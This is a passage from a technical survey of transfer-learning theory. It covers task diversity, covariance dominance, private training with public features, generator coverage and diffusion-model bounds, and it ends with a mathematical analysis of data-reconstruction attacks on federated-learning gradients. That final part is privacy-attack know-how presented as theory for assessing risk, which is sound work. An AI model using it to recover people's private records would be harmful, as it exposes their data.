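The term ε is worse in one respect, because no amount of data reduces it. It allows for targets that the source tasks do not quite cover. Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which h is a single weighted sum of the inputs and each head is an increasing curve. If the target's curve lies within ε of some weighted average of the source curves, the tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse with ν at least 1/T. The factor 1/T reflects how much the average over source tasks can understate the target's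 error. For example, if h′ is bad for only one of 50 source tasks and the target resembles that task, the average understates the target's error by a factor of 50.

### Covariance dominance

Transfer can fail even with diverse heads if the source inputs are too uniform. Suppose every label, in the source and in the target, is a multiple of a + b. Every head uses this single feature, so the tasks are as diverse as they can be. But if all the source photographs have the black background from the first section, then b = 0 in all of them, and a, a + b and a + 10b fit the source data equally well. These features give very different predictions on bright target photographs. This is the reverse of the earlier counterexample, in which b varied in the source photographs but no source label depended on it.

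Du and colleagues exclude this with covariance dominance. Let Σ_t be the covariance matrix of the inputs in source task t, and Σ_target that of the target inputs. They require a constant c > 0 with

$$\Sigma_t\ \succeq\ c\,\Sigma_{\text{target}}\quad\text{for every source task } t,$$

which means that in every direction the source inputs have at least c times the variance of the target inputs. It is enough if this holds for a constant fraction of the source tasks. The source term in their bound is divided by c. In the running example of the previous section (1000 inputs, 10 features, 50 tasks with 4000 examples each, 100 target examples), that term was 0.05 for c = 1. For c = 0.025 it is 2, and below that the theorem no longer applies, because it also requires c times 4000 to be at least the number of target examples.

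Covariance dominance is not enough when the features are nonlinear. Suppose the source inputs are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the target inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]. The source variance is 1 and the target variance is 1/3, so covariance dominance holds with c = 3. But the features x² and |x| are equal on every source input and differ on almost every target input. This helps explain why Du and colleagues assume identical input distributions for nonlinear features.

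Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning*, replace that assumption with a weaker one. For a candidate representation g, the leftover is the part of the true features that no linear function of g can predict. Its covariance on the target inputs must be at most μ_X times its covariance on each source task's inputs. If all tasks have the same inputs, μ_X = 1. If the features are linear, covariance dominance implies the condition with μ_X = 1/c. In the example with x² and |x|, the leftover is zero on the source and nonzero on the target, so no finite μ_X exists.

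The main theorems differ in what they assume about inputs, sometimes within one paper:

| Result | Features | Assumption about the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, main linear theorem | linear, k of them | may differ between tasks, subject to covariance dominance and light tails |
| Du and colleagues, general theorem | nonlinear, k of them | same distribution in all tasks |
| Du and colleagues, high-dimensional theorem | linear, limited by size of weights | same covariance in all tasks, light tails |
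| Du and colleagues, neural networks | one hidden layer | same distribution in all tasks |
| Tripuraneni and colleagues | nonlinear | same distribution in all tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | nonlinear | may differ, subject to a finite μ_X |
| *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* | linear, slightly different in each task | may differ, with light tails and variance between two positive constants in every direction |

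The nonlinear theorems of Du and Tripuraneni therefore do not apply when the source and target images come from different places, even if the representation is shared.

### Diversity relative to one target

Zhang and colleagues also relax the condition on the heads. Du's version requires the source tasks to cover all k directions, including those that a given target never uses. For labels that are single numbers, Zhang and colleagues need only that the target head w₀ lies in the span of the source heads. They measure how well the source heads cover it by

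$$\mu_F=w_0^\top M^{+}w_0,\qquad M=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_tw_t^\top,$$

where M⁺ is the inverse of M, or the pseudo-inverse if M has no inverse. In the 49–1 split, a target that uses a has μ_F = 1.02 and a target that uses b has μ_F = 50. The source data are nearly ideal for one and poor for the other, a difference that σ_k alone hides.

This matters in practice because nobody knows the true k. An engineer might choose a network whose last layer has 512 outputs when the tasks need only 10. W then has at most 10 nonzero singular values, so σ₅₁₂ is zero. Du's condition fails even though nothing is wrong with the data, while the span condition is unaffected.

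With linear heads, Zhang and colleagues prove that 1/ν is at most μ_X μ_F, so the effects of poor input coverage and poor head coverage multiply in the bound. Either can prevent transfer on its own. If the source and target inputs never overlap, success on the source generally gives no information about the target, even when all the heads are identical. Transfer is also generally impossible when the target head lies outside the span of the source heads, even if all the input distributions are identical.

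Zhang and colleagues give a simple estimator for whether a learner's sources are diverse enough. For a given representation, it estimates a version of ν that they define as the average source shortfall divided by the target shortfall. They prove that the estimator converges to the right value as the datasets grow if the labels contain no noise; with noise, they expect it to be biased. It also requires labelled target examples, which are scarce in few-shot learning. It could help someone with a moderately large target dataset choose between sources, but it can't be used to certify a source for an unseen target.

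### Newer attempts to weaken the conditions

Most recent theory applies the same conditions in new settings. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) still assumes that all source tasks and the target share one true linear representation. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) studies operators that turn a function of an outcome into its expected value given the input, with applications to systems that change over time. Its heads are matrices, and its diversity condition weights each direction by how much the shared output features vary along it, but the training tasks must still use all shared directions. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) requires the new task's head to lie in the span of the training heads and each new input to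 depend sufficiently on the training inputs. It states that there is no guarantee for a task with wholly unexplored functions or for inputs almost unrelated to the training data.

Fukuchi and colleagues prove a theorem in which source data can improve the target's learning rate. They draw the source datasets at random instead of imposing a condition on the source heads. They assume that, for any representation and any possible target, a random source has a reasonable chance of being about as hard to learn as the target. The number of sources must then grow slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of examples per source. This assumption also excludes the missing feature. If some targets need b, they are hard to learn with a representation that lacks it, so some sources must be similarly hard to learn with that representation.

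Duong, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Task Diversity*, do drop the diversity condition, in a different kind of problem. Their learner faces a sequence of N linear bandit tasks. In each of τ rounds per task it picks an action and receives a noisy reward that is linear in the action, and its regret is the reward it loses by not always picking the best one. The coefficients of all tasks lie in one k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, but the tasks may arrive in any order and some directions may appear late or never. If the available actions form an ellipsoid, the total regret is at most of order

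$$Nk\sqrt{\tau}+N^{2/3}\tau^{2/3}dk^{1/3}+Nd^2+\tau kd,$$

up to logarithms. The authors call this the first nontrivial result of its kind without task diversity, and in tests on synthetic data their algorithm beat baselines that rely on it.

The usual rate for solving each task alone is Nd√τ. Sharing improves on this rate only if √τ exceeds d and N exceeds k√τ. For d = 1000 and k = 10, that means more than a million rounds per task and more than 10,000 tasks, ignoring constants. The result is consistent with the counterexample at the start of this section, because a bandit learner that meets a new direction can still explore it within the task, while a few-shot learner with 100 examples can't.

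### When the representation is only roughly shared

So far all tasks have used exactly the same features. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* gives each task its own k-dimensional subspace and requires only that all of them lie near a central one. Let s be the sine of the largest angle between any task's subspace and the central subspace, so that s = 0 means exact sharing. There are T tasks with n examples each, and the error is the distance between the estimated and true coefficients of a task. The best guarantee is of order

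$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{dk}{nT}}+\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}+s,\ \ \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right\},$$

up to logarithms. The quantity on the right is the error of learning the task alone. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. (The algorithm attains it if the departures from the central subspace are evenly spread; in less favourable cases s may be multiplied by up to √k.)

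With d = 1000, k = 10, T = 50 and n = 4000, the terms that shrink with data add up to 0.27, while learning the task alone gives an error of 0.5. Sharing therefore helps as long as s is below about 0.23, an angle of 13 degrees. For s = 0.1, or about 6 degrees, the error with sharing is 0.37. With unlimited tasks it would fall only to 0.15, of which s contributes 0.1. More data from other tasks can't remove the s term, because those tasks use different features. Learning the task alone avoids the term, but would need more than about d/s² = 100,000 examples to bring the error below 0.1.

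The error caused by s is harder to avoid for a few-shot target. If the learner freezes the central features and fits only a head, a target with coefficients of length 1 can lie up to s outside the frozen subspace. With inputs of variance 1 in every direction, this leaves a squared error of up to s², however many source and target examples there are. That is only 0.01 at s = 0.1, much less than the other errors in the running example, but at s = 0.5 it is 0.25 and would dominate them.

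The algorithm achieves the smaller of the two rates without knowing s. It first fits each task alone and finds the subspace that best summarises the fitted coefficients. It then refits each task with a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards this subspace but lets them move away when the task's own data strongly support it. Up to constants, it therefore never does worse than learning each task alone, a guarantee that the two-stage method of Du and colleagues lacks.

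The same analysis also covers cases where a fraction of the tasks are arbitrary, for instance because someone has tampered with their data. In the running example, one corrupted task in 50 adds about 0.45 to the guarantee for this algorithm, which removes nearly all the guaranteed benefit of sharing. The lower bound rises by only about 0.003, so it remains unclear how much harm a corrupted task must do.

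### Can public features help with private data?

*On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (Thaker, Wu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing these conditions. A hospital might want to train a classifier on patients' images under differential privacy, which requires adding noise during training. With few records, the noise can ruin the classifier. The hospital could instead take features from a network trained on public images and train only a small head privately. But public images contain little that resembles sensitive data, and earlier experiments mostly avoided this problem by using similar datasets for both roles. Thaker, Wu and colleagues ask whether public features still help when the public and private data differ greatly.

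Their model is the linear one. Every task, public or private, has labels y = xᵀBα + noise with the same d × k matrix B and its own head α. The private head can be entirely unlike the public ones, so the public data alone may be useless for predicting private labels. The learner estimates the subspace of B from public data, projects the private inputs onto it, and runs differentially private regression on the resulting k numbers. Let γ bound the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces. If the private head has length 1, the excess risk is at most of order

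$$\gamma^2+(1+\gamma^2)\left(\frac{k}{n_2}+\frac{k^2\log(1/\delta)}{n_2^2\,\varepsilon_p^2}\right),$$

ignoring further logarithms, where n₂ is the number of private examples. The privacy parameters ε_p and δ mean that replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^{ε_p}, plus δ. The proof uses the fact that the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. The part of an input outside the estimated subspace is then independent of the part inside, so whatever the projection loses behaves like extra label noise with variance at most γ².

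Thaker and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for every private algorithm whose answer stays inside the estimated subspace. For these algorithms, the γ² term remains no matter how many private examples there are.

With d = 1000, k = 10, n₂ = 10,000, ε_p = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, private regression on all 1000 inputs has a bound of about 0.215. Perfect public features would lower it to about 0.001. But the method Thaker and colleagues use to estimate the subspace guarantees only that γ² is at most of order dk² divided by the number of public examples. With 200,000 public examples that is 0.5, so private regression on all the inputs has the better guarantee. It takes about 470,000 public examples to break even and 20 million to lower the bound to 0.006. Thaker and colleagues note that their method comes within a factor of √k of the lower bound on γ, so a better estimator could lower γ² by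 at most about a factor of k, which is 10 here.

The experiments use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, in a version trained on two billion image–caption pairs from the web. The private tasks are PCam (detecting tumours in images of lymph-node tissue), fMoW (sorting satellite images into 62 classes) and RESISC45 (satellite images in 45 classes). Without privacy, the test accuracies in percent were:

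| Method | PCam | fMoW | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 51.2 | 1.64 | 56.3 |
| Training from scratch | 78.2 | 19.7 | 41.9 |
| Retraining the whole network | 82.5 | 58.2 | 93.6 |
| Training only a linear head on CLIP's features | 83.5 | 42.1 | 91.7 |

On PCam and fMoW, CLIP alone does no better than guessing, yet a linear head on its features beats training from scratch on all three datasets. With private training at ε_p from 0.3 to 5, public features still raised accuracy by up to 67% over training from scratch, which reached only about 10% on the satellite datasets when ε_p was small. The gain on PCam was at most 4%. On the satellite data, training only the head privately did better than retraining the whole network, by more than 50% on RESISC45, which reverses the order of the last two rows. This fits the theorem, in which the penalty for privacy grows with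 the square of the number of trained parameters.

The small gain on PCam is consistent with a 2019 study by Raghu and colleagues, which found that pretraining on ImageNet helped little with medical images. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* cites the study for this finding.

Thaker and colleagues checked that CLIP's features on each private dataset vary mainly in a few directions, and argue that this, together with the accuracy of the linear heads, suggests a shared low-dimensional space. This check tests the shared-subspace assumption only indirectly, because the theorem is about the coefficients of the tasks, and features can vary in few directions while the labels depend on something else. On fMoW, retraining the whole network without privacy adds 16 points over a linear head, so CLIP's frozen features probably lack something this task needs.

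The theorem also covers a narrower kind of shift than the experiments. In the theorem, all tasks have the same Gaussian inputs, so covariance dominance holds automatically with c = 1, and the task diversity condition for the public tasks comes from Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan. Only the heads change between tasks, whereas in the experiments the images change too, from web pictures to tissue slides and satellite views. Satellite views are not entirely new to CLIP, however. Thaker and colleagues cite an estimate that they make up 0.03% of its training images, or about 600,000 pictures.

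## When does a generator learned on one distribution cover another?

The theorems so far concern labels. Reproducing the target data themselves takes more, because a feature map can discard whatever the labels don't need. What matters now is whether a generator G trained on the source can also output the points of the target. For a single target point x, the coverage error measures this:

$$c(x)=\min_z\|G(z)-x\|.$$

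The distance c(x) from a point x to the nearest point in the range of the generator G measures how well G covers x. For a whole target distribution, one can average c(x)² over its points or report the share of points for which c(x) is below some tolerance.

### Covering a distribution and matching it

*A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (Abdollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual aim of generative modelling as producing samples statistically similar to the training data. A generator that achieves this matches the distribution, so it produces each kind of image about as often as it appears in the data. Covering is a weaker condition, which requires only that every target point lie near something in the generator's range, however rarely the generator produces it.

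Suppose 99% of a generator's portraits show men and 1% show women, while the target consists only of women's portraits. The generator may cover this target perfectly, but it matches it very badly. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is at least 0.99, because the event "the portrait shows a man" has probability 0.99 under the generator and 0 under the target.

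A generator whose distribution closely matches the target covers most target points. The generator puts all its probability on its own range, so if its total variation distance to the target is at most δ, the range must contain at least a fraction 1 − δ of the target distribution. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of target points have a coverage error of zero. The remaining points, up to 5%, could be arbitrarily far from the range, so the bound doesn't guarantee coverage of any particular photograph.

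Enlarging the generator's range never increases the coverage error, so a small error is informative only if z is much shorter than x, or if the model also identifies which of its possible outputs are plausible.

### The linear case

Suppose x = Bz, where B is a d × k matrix. The range is a k-dimensional subspace, such as a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. Principal component analysis (PCA) estimates this subspace by keeping the k directions in which the source points vary most. If the source points have mean zero, contain no noise and vary in all k dimensions of the subspace, PCA finds it exactly.

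Every target point in that subspace then has zero coverage error, whatever the target's density. The target may be concentrated where the source had hardly any points, or even lie entirely outside the region the source occupied, because a small patch of a plane determines the whole plane.

Suppose the target point is (1, 1, 0.3). If the source varies along the first two axes, PCA learns G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, 0). The nearest output is (1, 1, 0), so the coverage error is 0.3. If the source varies only along the first axis, the nearest output is (1, 0, 0) and the error is √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1.04.

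The 0.3 arises because the point lies outside the plane of the first two axes. If the source fills that plane, no two-dimensional linear generator can produce both the source and this point, so the assumption of a shared G with k = 2 is false. Most of the 1.04 arises because a source that varies along one axis contains no information about the other. Even the point (1, 1, 0), which lies in the plane, would have an error of 1. For that point a shared generator exists, but the data are not enough to identify it. Covariance dominance rules out this kind of failure.

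With noisy data, it also matters how much the source varies in each direction. Let γ be the number of coordinates divided by the number of source points, and let ℓ be the variance along one direction of the subspace divided by the noise variance. A standard large-sample result gives the angle θ between this direction and PCA's estimate of it:

$$\cos^2\theta\approx\frac{1-\gamma/\ell^2}{1+\gamma/\ell}\quad\text{if }\ell^2>\gamma,$$

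and 0 otherwise. With 1000 coordinates and 100,000 source points, γ is 0.01. For ℓ = 1, the sine of the angle is about 0.14, so a target point one unit out along this direction has a coverage error of about 0.14. For ℓ = 0.1, the cosine is 0, and PCA does no better than guessing.

### Why the nonlinear case is harder

*Deep Learning Techniques for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (Ongie, Jalal and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a nonlinear generator with a network that bends a line segment into a curve in the plane. Unlike a plane, which can be extended from any patch of it, a curve can continue in different ways from the same piece.

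Suppose the true process is the parabola G(z) = (z, z²), where z lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between 2 and 3 in the target. The common-representation assumption holds exactly, with a single latent number. A network trained on the source might reproduce the parabola perfectly up to z = 1 and then follow the tangent, (z, 2z − 1). This is consistent with the source data, and networks built from piecewise linear units continue in straight lines far from their training data. The coverage error is then about 0.45 for the target point (2, 4) and about 1.79 for (3, 9). More source data from the same interval would not reduce either error.

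Training constrains a generator only at latent values that occur in the source data. Ng and colleagues avoid this limitation by assuming that every value of z has positive density in every dataset, but positive density may not be enough when data are finite. If one source photograph in 100,000 has z above 1, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

Even when the source has plenty of data, the training method may leave gaps in what the generator covers. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a discriminator to tell generated images from real ones, and a generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator's loss is an average over generated images, so it has no term for a real image that the generator never produces. Training therefore pushes the generator to cover such an image only indirectly. *MineGAN* (Wang, Gonzalez-Garcia et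 al., 2019) notes that a discriminator should also lower its score for images that appear more often among the generated images than among the real ones, which pushes the generator towards images it produces too rarely. When this pressure is too weak, the generator produces only a few kinds of image, a failure known as mode collapse.

Other methods penalise omissions directly. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to reconstruct every training image from a short code. A flow-based model is an invertible network that learns to give every training image a high probability, and its loss rises sharply if it gives any of them almost none. Two generators trained on the same source can therefore cover different sets of images.

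### Measured coverage errors

In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) measured coverage error on test images from the same datasets they trained on. They trained a VAE with 20 latent variables on MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels each) and a GAN with 100 latent variables on CelebA (celebrity faces, 12,288 pixel values each). For each test image, they used gradient descent to search for the z whose output best matched the full image. The average squared error per pixel was 0.005 on MNIST and 0.020 on CelebA.

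The typical error is about 7% of a pixel's full range for both faces and digits. The raw face error is four times as large because face pixels range from −1 to 1, while digit pixels range from 0 to 1. These errors occurred without any shift between datasets, so a generator may have noticeable error on its own distribution even before transfer adds to it.

Gradient descent might not find the best z, so the measured values are upper bounds on the true coverage error. To test the search, Bora and colleagues drew latent vectors at random, generated images from them and tried to recover those images from a limited number of random measurements. The recovery was almost perfect, which suggests that the search works well for images in the generator's range. Bora and colleagues assume that it works equally well for real images.

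Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, trained GANs on CelebA and tested them on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), another face dataset, which contains more of the features rare in CelebA, such as beards, glasses, darker skin and older faces. One GAN's reconstruction of a bearded man with glasses had neither beard nor glasses. Another failed completely on darker skin tones and accessories.

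The error has several possible causes. The latent vector may be too short, mode collapse may have removed some kinds of face, the training set may be biased, and the discriminator penalizes images that look unlike the training data. The experiments do not show how much each cause contributes. The latent vectors were about 1% as long as the images, so length alone could explain part of the error.

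Their alternative was Glow, a flow-based model whose latent vector is as long as the image. Because every step of the network is invertible, each image has its own z and the coverage error is zero. Trained on the same celebrity faces, Glow kept the beards and glasses. It even helped recover pictures of cars, doors and butterfly wings from random measurements, with lower errors than a classical method that assumes only that images are sparse.

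However, the range also includes every undesired image, even pure static. Everything the model has learned about faces is now in the probabilities it assigns to different values of z. These probabilities were less reliable far from the training data. On images unrelated to faces, the network sometimes became unstable and its outputs grew very large. When Asim and colleagues used it to fill in missing parts of such images, the results deteriorated.

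A theorem in the same paper shows that zero coverage error does not make an image easy to recover. Let G be an invertible matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, let z be Gaussian, and suppose that someone sees m random linear measurements of x = Gz and picks the most probable x that fits them. The expected squared error then satisfies

$$\sum_{i>m}\sigma_i^2\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\|\hat x-x\|^2\ \le\ m\sum_{i>m-2}\sigma_i^2.$$

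The left side is the average squared coverage error of the best linear generator with m latent numbers. An invertible generator given m measurements therefore does no better than that linear generator given the full image. But the invertible generator can improve with each additional measurement, whereas a generator with a fixed short z stops improving once it reaches its coverage error.

The upper bound is loose. For 1000 coordinates, σᵢ = 1/i and m = 100, the theorem places the error between 0.009 and 0.92, and the total variance is 1.64. The lemma behind the upper bound allows a comparison with a generator of any smaller dimension, not just m − 2. Choosing dimension 50 instead of 98 lowers the upper bound to about 0.038.

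Image generation has largely moved from these generators to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. The noise has as many numbers as the image, or as a compressed version of it. Like Glow, such a model can in principle output almost anything (or anything its decompression network can express), so what matters is how improbable the model makes the target, rather than whether the target lies in its range. A wider range doesn't prevent features of the source from appearing in a target where they don't belong. Abdollahzadeh and colleagues, who review more than 230 papers on training generators with few images, call this problem "incompatible knowledge transfer" and list it among the main difficulties.

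### Reusing a fixed generator

If source and target share G, we should be able to keep G fixed and learn only how often each value of z occurs in the target. Wang and colleagues did this with a small network M, the miner, which transforms random noise u into the generator's input z, so that the outputs are G(M(u)). They call a target on-manifold if it overlaps substantially with the source distribution and off-manifold if the overlap is negligible. For a generator of all faces, women's faces are on-manifold and cats are off-manifold.

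Their experiment on handwritten digits gives the cleanest comparison, because each digit serves as the target in both settings. The generator was trained on all ten digits in the on-manifold setting and without the target digit in the off-manifold setting. They measured the results with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of image features in the generated and real sets; lower is better. Averaged over the digits, the FID was 13.5 on-manifold and 21.5 off-manifold.

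The increase in FID varied widely between digits. For the digit 9, the FID rose only from 11.3 to 12.5, and many of the generated nines looked like modified fours. For the digit 7, it rose from 12.9 to 24.8. A classifier misread 5.7% of the generated digits on-manifold and 6.0% off-manifold, so most of the unseen digits were at least recognisable. A generator's range can evidently include classes absent from its training data, presumably because the network recombines strokes learned from other digits.

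Wang and colleagues tested BigGAN, a large generator trained on ImageNet, on five ImageNet classes (on-manifold) and five kinds of scene from another dataset (off-manifold). Without any change to the generator, the FID was 61.8 on-manifold and 82.3 off-manifold, but the targets differ, so coverage may not explain the whole gap. They then retrained the generator, which changes its range. This lowered the FID by 9.5 on-manifold and by only 3.9 off-manifold. If coverage were the main obstacle off-manifold, retraining should have helped more there, though 500 images per class may have been too few to teach the generator new kinds of scene.

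FID also measures how well the distributions match, not whether an individual target image lies near the range. A miner that failed to find the right values of z would raise the FID even if the coverage error were zero. A clear answer about coverage would require searching for the best z for each target image, as Bora and colleagues did.

Combining generators can only reduce the coverage error, because a target point needs to be close to just one of the ranges. Wang and colleagues gave their method four generators, trained on living rooms, kitchens, bridges and churches. When the target was towers, it drew 87% of its images from the bridge and church generators, and when the target was bedrooms, it drew 85% from the living room and kitchen generators. In both cases it achieved a better FID than retraining a single generator, even before it changed any of the four.

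### A theorem for conditional diffusion models

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning*, prove that a shared representation can reduce the data that a diffusion model needs for a new task. Their models are conditional: given a condition y, such as a text prompt, they generate data x that fit it. What the tasks share is a representation of the condition, not of the data. There is a single map h, which reduces d numbers in y to k features, such that in every task t

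$$P_t(x\mid y)=P_t(x\mid h(y)).$$

Two tasks may therefore map the same prompt to entirely different images, as long as both use the same few features of the prompt.

A diffusion model needs the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density. The score gives the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. Cheng and colleagues use the two-stage method from supervised learning, with the score network as the head. They use T source tasks with n₁ examples each, and n₂ target examples.

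They first bound the average squared gap between the learned and the true score. Write C(F) and C(H) for the complexity of the score networks and of the candidate representations, and let the source tasks be (ν, ε)-diverse, which is the task diversity condition with the score-matching loss in place of the prediction loss. Up to logarithms, and apart from an approximation error that larger networks can reduce, the gap is at most of order

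$$\frac{C(H)+T\,C(F)}{\nu n_1T}+\frac{C(F)}{n_2}+\varepsilon.$$

Learning from the target data alone would give a bound of (C(H) + C(F))/n₂. With transfer, as in supervised learning, the n₂ term no longer includes the complexity of the representation. The bound also has no square root, so it shrinks faster than the general bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues.

A second theorem turns this into a bound on the total variation distance between the generated and the true distribution, averaged over conditions. If x has p coordinates, n₂ is no larger than n₁ and the source tasks are perfectly diverse (ν is a constant and ε = 0), the distance is at most of order

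$$n_2^{-1/(p+k+9)}+(n_1T)^{-1/(d+2)},$$

compared with n₂^(−1/(p+d+9)) without transfer. With p = 10, k = 2 and d = 100, halving the target term takes 2²¹, or about 2 million, times as many target examples, instead of 2¹¹⁹ times as many. But halving the source term takes 2¹⁰² times as much source data. For a small colour photograph with p = 12,288, even the first number becomes 2 to the power 12,299. The theorem shows that a shared representation helps, and by which route, but at any realistic sample size it guarantees nothing about images.

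For each task, the result also assumes that the density of x is smooth and falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian, and that h and the score do not change too abruptly. Task diversity can be replaced by the assumption that all tasks, including the target, are drawn at random from one environment, but the source term then becomes T^(−1/(d+2)) and adding examples per source task no longer shrinks it.

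The smoothness assumption guarantees coverage. If the score is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at most in proportion to the change in x, the logarithm of the density is finite everywhere, so every point has positive density in every task. Source photographs that all have a perfectly black background would violate this, because their distribution gives no density to any other background. The theorem is therefore about matching when the source already gives positive density to everything in the target, and it still requires target examples to learn the new score network.

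Cheng and colleagues contrast their result with 2024 work by Yang and colleagues on unconditional diffusion models. Yang and colleagues assume that the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace and that the latent vector has the same distribution in source and target. Only the linear map from latent vector to data changes and has to be relearned. This reverses the generative form of the common-representation assumption, in which G stays the same and the distribution of z changes. The resulting target term is of order n₂^(−1/4), so halving it takes only 16 times as many target examples. Cheng and colleagues call the assumption of a shared latent distribution "stringent".

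### Comparing latent distributions

In *Graph Transfer Learning via Shared Latent Geometry*, Wu, Campbell and Scaglione (2026) assume a shared decoder and ask how far the distribution of z may move. Their main application is estimating the voltage at every point in an electricity network from a few meters. Each network is a graph with its own size and layout. During training, one encoder receives the complete simulated state of a network, and a second receives only the meter readings and a description of the network. Both learn to produce similar latent vectors, from which a single decoder estimates the voltages. Only the second encoder and the decoder are used after training.

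Let μ be the distribution of latent vectors that the second encoder produces on a new network, and μ* the corresponding distribution pooled over the training networks. Wu and colleagues measure the distance between them by W₂, the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Their sufficient condition for transfer is that this distance is small, because the error on the new network is at most

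$$\varepsilon_D+L\,\big(\varepsilon_c+W_2(\mu,\mu^*)\big).$$

The constant L limits how quickly the loss can change with z, and ε_c measures how far apart the two encoders are on the training networks. The term ε_D is the decoder's error on the new network when z follows the training distribution of the first encoder. Wu and colleagues estimate ε_D from the training networks, which is valid only if the same z means the same thing on the new network. This is the common-representation assumption, and it is needed even when the latent distributions are close.

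The source and target latent distributions also need not be close in general. Suppose z is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and always 0.9 in the target, and the decoder is perfect on the whole interval. It is then perfect on the target as well, although W₂ is about 0.49. Wu and colleagues prove a converse only under an identifiability condition, which requires the error to rise by some minimum amount when the latent distribution moves away from the reference. The example violates that condition. Their criterion is therefore closer to a test of whether the distributions match than of whether the source covers the target, and it may reject a target that the decoder handles well.

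In practice, 7,501 of 10,000 newly generated candidate networks were rejected because their latent distributions were farther from the training data than the threshold allowed. This screening used the first encoder, which needs the complete state. Retraining on 2,000 of the rejected networks lowered the estimate of ε_D from 0.209 to 0.112. The retrained model's errors were then within the bound on 95 of 100 networks it had never seen.

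The 95% pass rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it probably follows from how Wu and colleagues chose L. They describe L for the electricity networks as an empirical 95th percentile. In a simulation on 150 artificial graphs, they set L to the 95th percentile of the values that the test graphs themselves would need to satisfy the bound, so the pass rates for the three families of graphs (87%, 100% and 98%) necessarily average 95%. The voltage estimates are better evidence of transfer. With meters at 10% of the points, the root-mean-square error was 0.0104, against 0.0154 for a conventional solver that knew the exact layout of each network. With meters at half the points, the solver was slightly better, at 0.0077 against 0.0085.

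### Estimating coverage from a target sample

Someone with target data can estimate coverage directly. They set aside N target points not used to train or adjust the generator, search for the z whose output is closest to each, and record the remaining distances. If none exceeds a tolerance τ, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/N of the target distribution has a coverage error above τ. With 300 photographs, that is 1%. The guarantee holds even if the search is imperfect, because a poor search can only make the distances too large.

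A large distance is harder to interpret, because the point may lie far from the range or the search may have got stuck. Restarting the search from several values of z helps. The check that Bora and colleagues ran on generated images also helps, but those images lie in the range, so success on them does not prove that the search finds the nearest point in the range when the target lies outside it.

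Coverage also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a generator reproduces a face perfectly except for the glasses, which change 5% of the pixel values by 0.5 each on a scale from −1 to 1. The squared error per pixel is 0.0125, less than the 0.020 that Bora and colleagues measured for an average celebrity face. By this measure the generator covers the photograph better than average, even though it has lost the glasses, which may identify the person.

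No amount of source data can replace the target sample, because source photographs with black backgrounds look the same whether the target backgrounds are black or bright. The latent-distribution test of Wu and colleagues also needs a target sample, in this case meter readings from the new network.

In a reconstruction attack, the target data are the private records. An attacker with other samples from the same distribution can use them to estimate coverage, but one with only a similar public dataset has to assume that the coverage error is small. The observed gradient or embedding provides only a limited check on coverage. If the attacker finds no generator output that reproduces it, either the generator does not cover the private record or the search failed. Even an output that does reproduce it may be far from the private record, because the forward map can discard the details that the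 generator lacks.

The owner of the records can measure a public generator's coverage error on the private data, which an attacker cannot do. A small error suggests that an attacker could use the generator to approximate the records, but a large error does not show that the records are safe, because an attacker may have a better generator.

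## How does the assumption enter a bound on reconstruction error?

An attacker who holds a generator still has to pick out the right output. The private record x is hidden, and the attacker sees only something derived from it. In federated learning, for instance, many devices train one model together without sharing their raw data, and each sends the server a gradient, which describes how the model's weights should change to fit that device's data better. Recovering a cause from its effect is an inverse problem, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, analyse reconstruction in these terms. The attacker observes

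$$y=F(x)+\eta,$$

where F is the forward map and η is noise, which the sender may add on purpose. The attacker knows F. (For a gradient, F depends on the model's weights, which the server has.) With a generator G, a natural guess is the output that best explains the observation:

$$\hat x=G(\hat z),\qquad \hat z\in\arg\min_z\|F(G(z))-y\|.$$

The attack error ‖x̂ − x‖ can't be smaller than the generator's coverage error ε at x, because x̂ is an output of the generator. A useful bound has to establish that the attack error isn't much larger than ε.

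### The basic bound

The bound needs two constants. L limits how much F changes when its input changes, so that ‖F(u) − F(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖. The constant γ gives a lower bound, but only when u and v are both outputs of the generator. In that case ‖F(u) − F(v)‖ ≥ γ‖u − v‖, so two different outputs never look too similar to the attacker.

Let x̄ be the output closest to x, at distance ε. By the triangle inequality, x̄ explains the observation fairly well:

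$$\|F(\bar x)-y\|\ \le\ \|F(\bar x)-F(x)\|+\|\eta\|\ \le\ L\varepsilon+\|\eta\|.$$

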